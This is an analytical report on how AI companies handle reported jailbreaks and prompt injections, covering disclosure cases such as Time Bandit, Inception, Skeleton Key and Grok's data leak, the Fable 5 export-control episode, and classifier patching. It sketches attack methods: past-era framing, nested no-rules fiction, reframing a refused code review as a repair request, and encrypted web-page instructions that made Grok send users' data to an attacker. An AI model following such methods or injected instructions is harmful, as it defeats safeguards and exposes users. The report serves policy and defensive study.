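Public pressure has had limited effect. Leading AI companies promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. The Federation of American Scientists reported that few had done so almost a year later. An open letter calling for a safe harbour gathered more than 350 signatures, according to a Stanford HAI policy brief.

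### Shared reporting and the law

Even if every company offered a safe harbour, the finder would still have to contact each affected company separately. In 2025 Longpre led a follow-up proposal for a standard flaw report and a system for sending reports to everyone a flaw might affect. For jailbreaks, that would be more useful than another bounty, because a method that works on one model may well work on others.

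The industry has begun with the narrower problem of agreeing on how serious a jailbreak is. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said in mid-2026 that AI companies had no consistent way to assess or respond to jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft severity scale would help companies assess them but wouldn't require any company to share a report.

Two of the main AI laws do not clearly oblige a company to act on an outsider's report. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents to regulators. California's frontier AI law, signed in 2025, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. A jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm would usually not count as an incident under either law, and neither gives the finder a right to a reply or a fix. The EU duty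 to reduce systemic risks could still matter in the worst cases, since a company that ignored a credible report of a universal jailbreak for biological weapons would struggle to show that it was meeting that duty.

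## What have providers done when jailbreaks were reported?

Providers rarely publish their side, so most of what we know about their responses comes from the people who reported the jailbreaks. That skews the record, because finders who feel ignored have a reason to go public, while a jailbreak that a provider quietly fixes to the finder's satisfaction may never become public. The public cases range from two orderly disclosures in 2024 to a complaint in late 2026 that Anthropic had not fixed a jailbreak it called resolved.

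### Companies that found the flaw themselves

Anthropic, itself a provider, found and studied many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a prompt with faked dialogues. Before publishing its research on 2 April 2024, the company confidentially described the attack to academics and to researchers at competing AI companies.

Anil and colleagues gave several reasons for then making the attack public. They had found it hard to fix and wanted more people working on it. They also hoped to "foster a culture where exploits like this are openly shared" by AI companies and researchers. They thought the attack was unlikely to stay secret, because it was very simple and others had already studied shorter versions. They didn't think the models of the time posed truly catastrophic risks, so they preferred to work on the problem before more dangerous models arrived.

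Anthropic said it had already put mitigations on its own systems, but didn't specify which. It knew that a short enough context window would fix the problem completely by leaving no room for hundreds of dialogues. But customers would have lost the benefits of long inputs, so Anthropic looked for another solution.

It is hard to tell what the rivals did with the warning. Meta's Llama 3 report, released a few months later, describes training against many-shot attacks, but Meta could also have learned of them from the published paper.

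Microsoft handled Skeleton Key in much the same way in June 2024. In this attack, the attacker asks the model to amend its rules rather than drop them, so that it answers dangerous questions with a warning instead of refusing. Microsoft found that models from the Gemini, Claude, Llama, GPT and Mistral families were vulnerable to differing degrees, according to chichi0513 (2026) in *Day 9｜Jailbreak*, part of an AI security series for a Taiwanese developers' site.

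Microsoft said it had told other providers about the attack before publishing it. It also added detection of the attack to Prompt Shields, a filter for models that run on its Azure cloud. Because the filter is separate from the model, someone who used the same model elsewhere got only whatever protection its developer or host had added.

Two months earlier, Microsoft had published Crescendo, the attack that escalates over several messages, and then updated the protections on its own AI systems. Crescendo still worked on most requests to the Google and DeepSeek models in the 2026 tests by Hung and colleagues, which is a reason not to read too much into such updates. Those tests didn't cover Microsoft's products, so they don't show whether its own fix worked.

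In both companies' cases, the finder already had contacts at the other providers and didn't have to persuade a reviewer that the flaw was real, two advantages an outsider lacks.

### Time Bandit

In November 2024 David Kuszmar, a freelance AI security researcher, was studying how ChatGPT makes decisions when he noticed that it mostly failed to track the date. He used this to create Time Bandit, a jailbreak that sets a conversation in a past era and moves gradually towards forbidden subjects while the model still fails to track the date. The technology news site BleepingComputer used it to get malware instructions from ChatGPT, on the pretext of helping a mathematician in 1789 who had modern technology.

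According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, Kuszmar contacted OpenAI soon after his discovery, and the company referred him to Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts its bug bounty. SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics* notes that the bounty excluded jailbreaks. Kuszmar also tried the FBI and other US authorities, which showed no interest. He then approached OpenAI again together with BleepingComputer, without success. The company answered only after he took the report to CERT/CC.

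OpenAI thanked Kuszmar for disclosing his findings and said it was "constantly working to make our models safer and more robust against exploits". The statement doesn't mention a particular fix, but CERT/CC described the flaw as mitigated when it published the case on 30 January 2025.

SC Media reports that BleepingComputer found Time Bandit still working that same morning. According to heise online, the jailbreak still worked after OpenAI's reply if users added a few small tricks. If these reports are accurate, the jailbreak had not been eliminated, though OpenAI may have partly mitigated it, since a change can block the reported wording but miss close variants.

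When CERT/CC staff reproduced the attack, ChatGPT deleted their prompt and told them it violated the usage policies, then answered it anyway, several times in a row. Some check had evidently recognised the request but did not stop the answer. OpenAI might have been able to fix that in ordinary code, without retraining the model. One version of the attack also worked for people who had not logged in, so account bans would not have stopped them.

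### Inception and the missing statements

In Kuszmar's next jailbreak, Inception, the user asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario, then places another scenario inside it in which the AI has no safety rules. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 2025) lists eight affected services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral.

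The same note covers a jailbreak that Jacob Liddle reported. The user asks the model how it should not answer a request, then alternates between ordinary and forbidden questions. This worked on all the services except Meta AI. Both methods needed almost no rewording from one service to the next. CERT/CC considered them low in severity on their own, but thought a weakness common to so many systems increased the risk.

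It is hard to establish what the companies did about the jailbreak. CERT/CC writes in the "Solution" part of its 25 April 2025 note that various affected vendors provided statements and "have altered services to prevent the jailbreak", but it prints only one statement, from DeepSeek. It records that it received none from the other six companies with an entry (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and X). Microsoft has no entry, although its Copilot is on the list of affected services.

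DeepSeek's statement doesn't mention any change to its service either. The company replied on 27 March, three weeks after CERT/CC notified it. The example it had received apparently included what looked like DeepSeek's internal parameters and system prompt. DeepSeek said the model had made these up, so nothing had leaked, and called the report a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a flaw in the system's architecture. It promised to keep improving the model's protection.

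DeepSeek may well have been right about the leak, since models often invent such details, but it conceded the jailbreak. CERT/CC still gives DeepSeek the status "Not Affected" for Inception, in the same note that lists it as affected. The status probably reflects the company's view that a jailbreak isn't a vulnerability, so it isn't evidence that the model resisted the attack.

Some of the other six may have replied despite their blank entries, since CERT/CC also left OpenAI's entry blank in its separate Time Bandit note while quoting an OpenAI spokesperson. Anthropic's blank entry is therefore not evidence that it ignored the report. In this note, CERT/CC doesn't name any company that changed its service or describe any change, so Anthropic and the others can't cite it as evidence of a fix, and outsiders have nothing specific to test.

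The companies also had unequal warning. CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on 6 March, 50 days before publication. It notified Meta on 18 March, 38 days before, and X on 8 April, 17 days before. When nearly the same prompts succeed everywhere, publishing the method for one company exposes all of them. A coordinator therefore can't simply give a company notified late more time, as it could with an ordinary software flaw in one product.

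### The Ben-Gurion study

In May 2025, researchers at Ben-Gurion University reported a universal jailbreak in the paper *Dark LLMs*. Okoone's *LLMs remain vulnerable to malicious jailbreaking*, a summary on a company blog, says it worked on several well-known systems in real-world conditions. According to the paper, the main idea had been online for more than seven months, and many of the models were still vulnerable. The providers therefore had a chance to find and block it before the researchers contacted them.

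The researchers told *The Guardian* that the companies' response to their warning was "underwhelming". Several companies did not reply, and others said jailbreaks were outside the scope of their bounties. When the newspaper asked for comment, OpenAI said its o1 model could reason about the company's safety policies, which made it more resistant to jailbreaks. Microsoft sent a link to a blog post about its defences. Both responses were about jailbreaks in general, and neither company said whether the reported method still worked.

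This is the finders' description of private correspondence, so it doesn't show what happened inside the companies. The companies' published bounty rules would lead anyone to expect an "out of scope" reply, and a company that sends one may still do something useful with the report. But the finder can't tell whether anyone who could act on the report ever read it.

### ChatGPT's images

In 2026 the British company Mindgard, which looks for ways around AI safeguards, publicised what appear to be two separate problems with ChatGPT's images.

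Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes a way to generate sexualised images of real and fictitious people. Mindgard dates its discovery to 1 January and its report to OpenAI to 28 January. It published 22 days later, on 19 February, after about half of CERT/CC's usual wait. Mindgard's timeline lists no reply or fix.

The later case got a clear response. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a BBC report from June, describes how small changes to a widely known prompt template made ChatGPT produce sexualised and violent images. The model was GPT-5.4, then the second-newest public version. Some images showed terrible injuries or hinted at sexual crimes, and they shocked Jim Nightingale, a safety researcher.

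The jailbreak is unusual because the user didn't ask for any of this. Mindgard's founder Peter Garraghan, a computer scientist at Lancaster University, described the instruction as completely innocent. A filter that reads only the user's message would be unlikely to block it, so the protection has to come from the model or a check on the finished image.

After the BBC published its report, OpenAI said it had investigated and added safeguards against this type of prompt. It also pointed to its existing protections, which combine automatic moderation with human review. InternetUA reports that the researchers then found other ways around the new restrictions. They said the problem had not entirely gone away, though OpenAI was still working on it.

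This is a rare case in which a provider announced a fix and the finders tested it. Without success rates, though, we can't tell how much the fix achieved. If the original prompt worked nearly every time and the replacements work once in a hundred attempts, OpenAI has made real progress, even though Mindgard is still correct that the safeguards can fail. Mindgard's business depends on finding such failures, so it has a reason to keep looking for them and to publicise what it finds.

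Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, compared the process to a cat-and-mouse game in which each new protection leads to new ways around it. Mindgard had earlier used flattery and gaslighting to get erotica, malicious code and instructions for explosives from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without asking for them directly.

### Claims that nobody can check

Some companies dispute the report. In June 2026, Pliny the Liberator, a well-known hobbyist, claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release. Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

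People can easily disagree about whether something is a jailbreak because they use the word differently. Wei and colleagues count any on-topic answer. A company that has built classifiers against a few severe dangers may count only the answers those classifiers are meant to block.

In July, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak method but withheld it. Withholding it protects the public if it works, but also prevents outsiders from confirming the claim. A provider can't fix the vulnerability directly unless Pliny shares the method privately, whereas it could copy a published prompt into its tests.

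### "Resolved"

In the same month, Kuszmar's article *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, described several weaknesses he had found in nearly all the major models. He called for companies to slow deployment and be more transparent, and for large-scale safety research before society relies on these systems any further. Ghost, the platform that carries his newsletter, credits him with two jailbreaks besides Time Bandit and Inception, 1899 and Severance.

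Kuszmar's complaint about Anthropic followed in the autumn. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek report on it, says he worked with colleagues from Carnegie Mellon's CERT and found seven ways to jailbreak language models. The models gave out recipes for Molotov cocktails and methamphetamine, and advice on building a plant to enrich uranium for weapons. Two of the seven worked on Claude. Kuszmar says he reported both to Anthropic and the company marked them "resolved".

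A few days before Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, he tried Inception again, about 20 months after CERT/CC first notified the company of the method. He says that Claude was still vulnerable to the same prompts and that Anthropic did not answer his reports.

If the account is accurate, "resolved" can't have meant that Claude would reliably refuse those prompts from then on. There are less damning explanations than a false claim of a fix. The word may have meant only that someone had closed the case, as it does in many reporting systems. Or Anthropic might have fixed the flaw in the model it was offering at the time, then released newer models without testing them on the old prompts. Customers would be exposed either way, but in the first case the company needs clearer labels, and in the second it needs to add every reported jailbreak to its pre-release tests.

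Kuszmar argues that even a very basic blacklist would have stopped the prompts. A blacklist could catch exact copies, but an attacker could get past it by changing a few words, so it would have improved the result of his retest much more than anyone's safety. His more telling point is that nobody seems to have rerun a known attack, which takes little effort.

His account is the only evidence for the "resolved" label and the retest, and one successful conversation wouldn't show how often Inception works. Providers also protect some subjects much more heavily than others, so Claude could give out a Molotov recipe even while its best defences, which cover other subjects, work as intended.

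Kuszmar also links the unanswered reports to incidents in which Claude agents got into outside computer systems. Those incidents look like a separate problem, unless somebody had jailbroken the agents.

He isn't the only person to complain of silence from Anthropic. In a self-published document, a researcher named Kloster describes sending six emails to six of the company's addresses over 27 days in 2026 and receiving no acknowledgement. Kloster had offered to keep the findings confidential as long as the disclosure process worked, and then published them unredacted. Whether or not the findings were as serious as Kloster believed, a short acknowledgement might have kept the details private for longer.

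### A flaw that went away without an announcement

Providers sometimes act on a report without saying what they changed. The software developer Simon Willison describes a paper on extracting the hidden reasoning of commercial models. Companies encrypt this reasoning before it leaves their servers, but all the models in a family used the same key. The researchers could therefore give an encrypted block from a strong model to the weakest model in the family and jailbreak the weaker one into copying out the plain text. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the easiest to exploit this way.

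All the providers acknowledged the report, and when the researchers later retried the attack, it no longer worked. Willison concludes that it "looks like this has now been fixed". A failed retry is weak evidence about the fix, because it is consistent with separate keys, a filter for this particular request, or extra training for the weak model. These would offer very different protection against the next variation of the attack.

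This case may have gone better than most because the shared key was an engineering decision that a company could reverse, and because the attack exposed something the companies wanted to keep from competitors, which gave them their own reason to act.

### Lockdown Mode, an ordinary software fault

According to several headlines in November 2026, researchers had bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that OpenAI introduced in June 2026. The setting limits the requests ChatGPT can send to outside websites, which makes it harder for an attacker who slips hidden instructions to ChatGPT to get the user's data out. The flaw was in the app's code, so the bypass was not a jailbreak.

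The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes a flaw that the security company Check Point found in how ChatGPT previews web pages inside a conversation. ChatGPT runs the previewed page in a sandbox, where it can't read the app's data or contact other sites without permission. ChatGPT intercepted direct attempts to open a new window, but the sandbox's settings still allowed pop-ups. By adding another frame inside the preview, an attacker could open a pop-up that the restrictions no longer covered and send chat data out through it.

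OpenAI fixed the fault on 18 September, and The Hacker News reported the details 48 days later, on 5 November. This is how coordinated disclosure is supposed to work. Check Point could identify the permission that caused the problem, OpenAI could change the code, and anyone can repeat the attack to check whether the pop-up still escapes. Inception cannot be traced to a setting in this way.

Ordinary software faults can recur too. A week earlier, Parameter Labs had described a different flaw in the same preview component. It let an attacker take over an account if the victim opened a shared chat and clicked on the preview. But fixing either flaw closes a specific route of attack, even if the component has other flaws.

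A flaw in Grok suggests that companies don't always act quickly, even when the user is the victim. Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa hid encrypted instructions on a web page, along with the key. When a user asked Grok to summarise the page, it decrypted the instructions, followed them, and sent the user's personal data to an address the attacker controlled. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that Grok's developer learned of the flaw in June 2026 and that Grok was still leaking data in August.

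This is a prompt injection, a type of problem companies usually accept reports about. Like a jailbreak, though, it relies on the model following instructions in a piece of text. Safeguards that scan the page as plain text don't decrypt it, so they detect nothing wrong. A provider can limit the damage with code, for example by restricting where the assistant may send data, which is the idea behind Lockdown Mode. Stopping the model from following the hidden instructions is much harder.

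### How the responses compare

The table lists the cases with enough detail to compare. The last three are not ordinary jailbreaks.

| Case | When the provider heard | When it became public | Response | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Before publication | April 2024 | Announced fix | Still worked on a small Llama model in 2025 |
| Skeleton Key | Before publication | June 2024 | Announced fix by Microsoft | Not known |
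| Time Bandit | Late 2024 | January 2025 | Out of scope, then a general statement and a reported mitigation | Still worked on the day of publication |
| Inception | March to April 2025 | April 2025 | Dispute from DeepSeek; unspecified changes by unnamed companies | Finder says it worked on Claude in November 2026 |
| Ben-Gurion jailbreak | By May 2025 | May 2025 | Silence or out of scope | Not known |
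| Sexualised ChatGPT images | January 2026 | February 2026 | Not known | Not known |
| GPT-5.4 images | By June 2026 | June 2026 | Announced fix | Finders got around it |
| Hidden reasoning | Not known | Not known | Acknowledgement, then an unannounced fix | Stopped working |
| Lockdown Mode | By September 2026 | November 2026 | Specific fix to the code | Not known |
| Grok data theft | June 2026 | August 2026 | No effective fix by August | Still worked in August |

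Who reports a jailbreak seems to matter at least as much as the contents of the report. OpenAI sent Kuszmar to a bounty that didn't cover his finding, then replied once CERT/CC presented the same finding. Its announcement about GPT-5.4 followed a BBC report. These cases are too few to be confident, and selection bias would exaggerate the pattern, since finders who get a prompt answer have less need of a coordinator or a journalist. But if the pattern is real, it puts hobbyists and independent researchers, who find many of the jailbreaks, at a disadvantage.

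Providers have good reasons to fix a jailbreak without announcing it. Attackers can learn from a detailed notice which layer has changed and where to look next, and announcing that a model is now safe encourages people to try to prove otherwise. Those reasons don't justify silence towards the finder, who already knows the method. The provider could privately tell the finder which models it had changed and ask them to test those models again, without revealing anything to the public.

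Public announcements could also be more specific at little risk. OpenAI's words about GPT-5.4 amount to "additional safeguards", and its Time Bandit statement was general enough to fit any jailbreak report. When Anthropic restored access to Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, it published a list of the cyber harms its classifiers are and are not designed to prevent. With such a list, the company and the person who reports an attack can at least agree on whether the attack defeated a safeguard or only reached a subject the safeguard was never meant to cover.

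## How did a jailbreak report lead to export controls on Claude Fable 5?

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing it. The US government had just imposed export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, the government had never before used export controls to stop a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

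### Two claims in one week

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The company says the model behind both can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5, the less restricted version, went only to a few trusted partners in Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 went on general release, with classifiers that pass risky requests to the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

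Soon after the launch, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny described a method involving several AI agents and posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only public information. It said that Pliny had got past the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers that guard the most dangerous subjects.

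Anthropic and most news reports trace the export controls to Amazon, although the bug bounty 0DIN blamed Pliny's jailbreak. White House adviser David Sacks also described the finder of the jailbreak that alarmed the government as a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, which is unlikely to describe Pliny, a pseudonymous hobbyist.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told Anthropic about their finding, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*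 (2026).

The call may have been partly solicited, since a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns.

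On Friday 12 June, the government phoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. The formal order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. US export rules treat sharing technology with a foreign national as an export, even within the country.

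The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute and logged the first failure at 9:59 p.m.

### What Amazon's researchers found

The most detailed outside account of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Anthropic showed her the report and asked for her opinion.

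According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. When they asked the models to fix the code instead, Fable 5 complied. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs.

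The second request gets around the refusal because a model has to find a flaw before repairing it. The request needs no persona, cipher or long conversation, and programmers ask for the same thing every day.

Anthropic describes the scripts a little differently, acknowledging in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Both descriptions could be right, because a thorough test of a repair triggers the flaw in the old version of the program and checks that nothing happens in the new one. The same script could therefore show an attacker how to exploit any unrepaired copy.

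### The government's reasons

According to Reuters' account in iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. CyberScoop reports that officials thought foreign adversaries could jailbreak Fable 5 if American researchers could.

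In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, anonymous officials made the stronger claim that the workaround had given Fable's users access to Mythos's full cyber abilities. One official told Axios that no other company's model posed the same threat, because none had reached Mythos's level. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

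Semafor reported that the government also suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the suspicion was based on. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

Officials also objected to how Anthropic had behaved. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked chief executive Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had received no details in the first call and had never refused to fix anything. Both accounts may describe the same conversations, because Anthropic was arguing that the bypass was minor, and officials who considered it an emergency could easily have heard that as a refusal. Nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier within the 90-minute deadline, so Anthropic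 could meet it only by withdrawing the model.

The jailbreak may have triggered a decision that some officials already wanted. Anthropic had quarrelled with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, although Sacks denied any connection. It had also added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to an earlier Mythos model. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

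But Anthropic had told the government several times about the launch, and a source close to the company said officials did not object.

### The objections

Anthropic did not dispute that the jailbreak existed. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called it narrow and said no tester had found a universal one. It argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry if the government applied the same standard to every company. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

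Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Moussouris's main objection was that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at defence, because defenders need a model that finds a flaw, repairs it and tests the repair. She also thought the controls would do little to slow attackers, who could use foreign and open-weight models instead. She had seen a similar mistake in 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement between governments, added rules on "intrusion software" so broad that they covered ordinary work such as reporting flaws and responding to attacks. She helped renegotiate those rules over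 several years. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls on Anthropic's models.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the method could have done. If asking for a repair got past the classifier on easy flaws, it might also have done so on difficult ones that only a Mythos-class model can find. Testing known and planted flaws can't show whether it would have. The officials who said the workaround gave access to the model's full abilities needed evidence that it worked on those difficult flaws, but neither Moussouris nor Anthropic describes any in the report.

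The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, later examined both the original safeguards and their replacement. Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the original safeguards failed completely.

The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick had relied on powers that lawmakers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Kessler confirmed in July that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said it did not need their review.

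### The model's return

Talks in Washington reached an impasse on 16 June. On 26 June the government let approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after nearly three weeks offline.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the method in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the app tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic warned that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

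Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the returning model scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, about ten points less than in June. Opus 4.8, which now handled Fable 5's blocked requests, scored 45.3%, so Fable 5 had lost roughly half its lead over that model. Fable 5's results on other professional tasks barely changed.

Moussouris considered her warning confirmed. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she wrote that other US developers were now under pressure to block too much as well, in case the government singled them out next. Anthropic's published rules lend her some support, because they list repairing simple or already identified flaws as harmless work that its classifiers are not meant to block. Much of what Amazon's researchers asked for seems to fit that description. Anthropic defends such blocks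 as a safety margin, in which it blocks some harmless requests to be surer of stopping dangerous ones.

Fable 5 remained available after its return. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) described a new restriction a week later, which was Anthropic's own plan to charge subscribers separately for the model. Anthropic postponed the plan after complaints.

Anthropic then loosened the safeguards in stages. In August it cut the number of biology requests that went to a weaker model by about 85%, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It changed the cybersecurity rules on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1. *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of Anthropic's coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of that reduction comes from a policy change that lets the model look for software flaws,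 not from more accurate classifiers.

Less than three months after the export controls, Fable users could openly request the kind of security review that Amazon's researchers had needed a workaround to get. When users ask Fable 5.1 to write exploits, carry out penetration tests or search compiled programs for flaws, it still passes those requests to Opus models.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons to loosen the rules. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

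### Reasons to report, publish or keep quiet

Nobody seems to have measured how the episode affected researchers' behaviour, but it plainly changed what can happen after a jailbreak is reported. Kuszmar had struggled to interest OpenAI or the FBI in Time Bandit, whereas Amazon's finding led to users losing access to a product within days, even though by Anthropic's account the finding gave attackers nothing new.

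A well-connected person who finds a jailbreak and thinks the company is responding too slowly now has a precedent for going to the government. Amazon told Anthropic first, but Jassy spoke to officials just two days after the launch instead of waiting the customary 90 days. A company could also go to the government to hurt a competitor, though there is no evidence that Amazon meant to, and it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

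The episode gives people who use these models in their work a reason not to report small bypasses, because a report might lead to them losing the tool or to a new classifier that obstructs them. The shutdown also interrupted testing by 0DIN, which had found 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5 when it lost access, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. It expected to find more for Fable 5.

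Anthropic has made private reporting easier. It has a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks and has announced a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. But its draft severity scale gives a method a higher score once it is public, so a finder who wants urgent action has a reason to publish. The scale would at least discourage panic over minor findings. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's method would get the lowest rating, however widely it was known.

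The order could also discourage AI developers from being open with the government, warned Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Anthropic, however, has publicly promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share its new safeguards with them for testing. The government will therefore probably hear about a serious jailbreak even if someone reports it to Anthropic in confidence.

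## How do providers patch a safety layer?

Anthropic responded to Amazon's report by training a new safety classifier, which is often the quickest way to patch a jailbreak. A classifier is usually much smaller than the model it protects, and retraining it does not affect the model's other abilities. It is difficult, however, to block the attack's many variations without blocking ordinary users.

### From report to release

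Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is the fullest public account of this process from a major provider. Anthropic wrote it for the launch of Claude Opus 4, its first model with stricter protections against helping people make weapons of mass destruction. At first the new classifiers covered only biological weapons, according to a companion document, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The report therefore describes how one company handles the subject it guards most closely.

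Anthropic learns of jailbreaks from its bug bounty and its own testers. It also pays outside companies to watch public forums and black markets, and uses slower, more powerful classifiers to check past conversations. These offline classifiers can't block an answer, but they can find jailbreaks that nobody has reported.

Someone then has to reproduce the attack. Anthropic has not published how many times its staff retry a reported prompt or how many of those attempts must succeed. For its bounties, it compares each answer with a list of details that an unrestricted model would typically give, and usually counts the answer as harmful if it scores at least half as well as the unrestricted model.

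Reproducing an attack can also reveal a fault outside the classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bounty report that seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the answers, but a bug in the surrounding code let users see up to 128 more tokens. Engineers can fix a bug like that without retraining anything.

When deciding how to respond to a jailbreak, Anthropic considers whether it is public, how well it works across questions, what a fix would require, and how the fix would affect legitimate users. It can often adjust a classifier in one to ten days. If an attack reveals a more basic weakness, designing a new defence may take weeks or months.

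Training is only a small part of those ten days. In a trial by Anthropic, creating a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but releasing it could take days longer. Anthropic divided about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks on its classifiers by date, trained the new classifier on variations of the older half, and tested it on the newer half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Testing on later attacks made the trial more realistic, but all the prompts came from the same testing programme, so the newer ones may have resembled the older ones more than an attack from outside the programme would.

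The new classifier also blocked more harmless text. On a set of advanced biology questions, the false alarm rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks it could reverse this by adding more harmless biology text to the training data. It has not said how large an increase in false alarms would stop it from releasing a patch, or whether it reruns every old jailbreak before releasing a new model.

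After the provider releases a patch, the monitors and the bounty show whether the attack still works. In 2025 Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than 10% to 20% of days. If each jailbreak took ten days to patch, that would allow for about four to seven a year. The prediction covers public jailbreaks, so it doesn't rule out one that somebody keeps secret for months.

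### Learning a class of attack from one example

An attacker can reword a blocked prompt, so *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a provider could block a whole class of attack after seeing one example.

The researchers first give the example to a language model, which summarises how the attack works and then writes a similar attack for a different harmful request. They call this jailbreak proliferation. They made 1,000 attempts for each of six kinds of attack, including many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo, Skeleton Key and ciphers.

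They then compared five ways of using the new examples:

- training a classifier that reads the user's input
- writing text patterns that match the attacks
- training a simple detector on numerical summaries of the prompts
- showing an existing classifier the five most similar known attacks each time it judges a prompt
- adding a protective instruction to the end of the user's prompt

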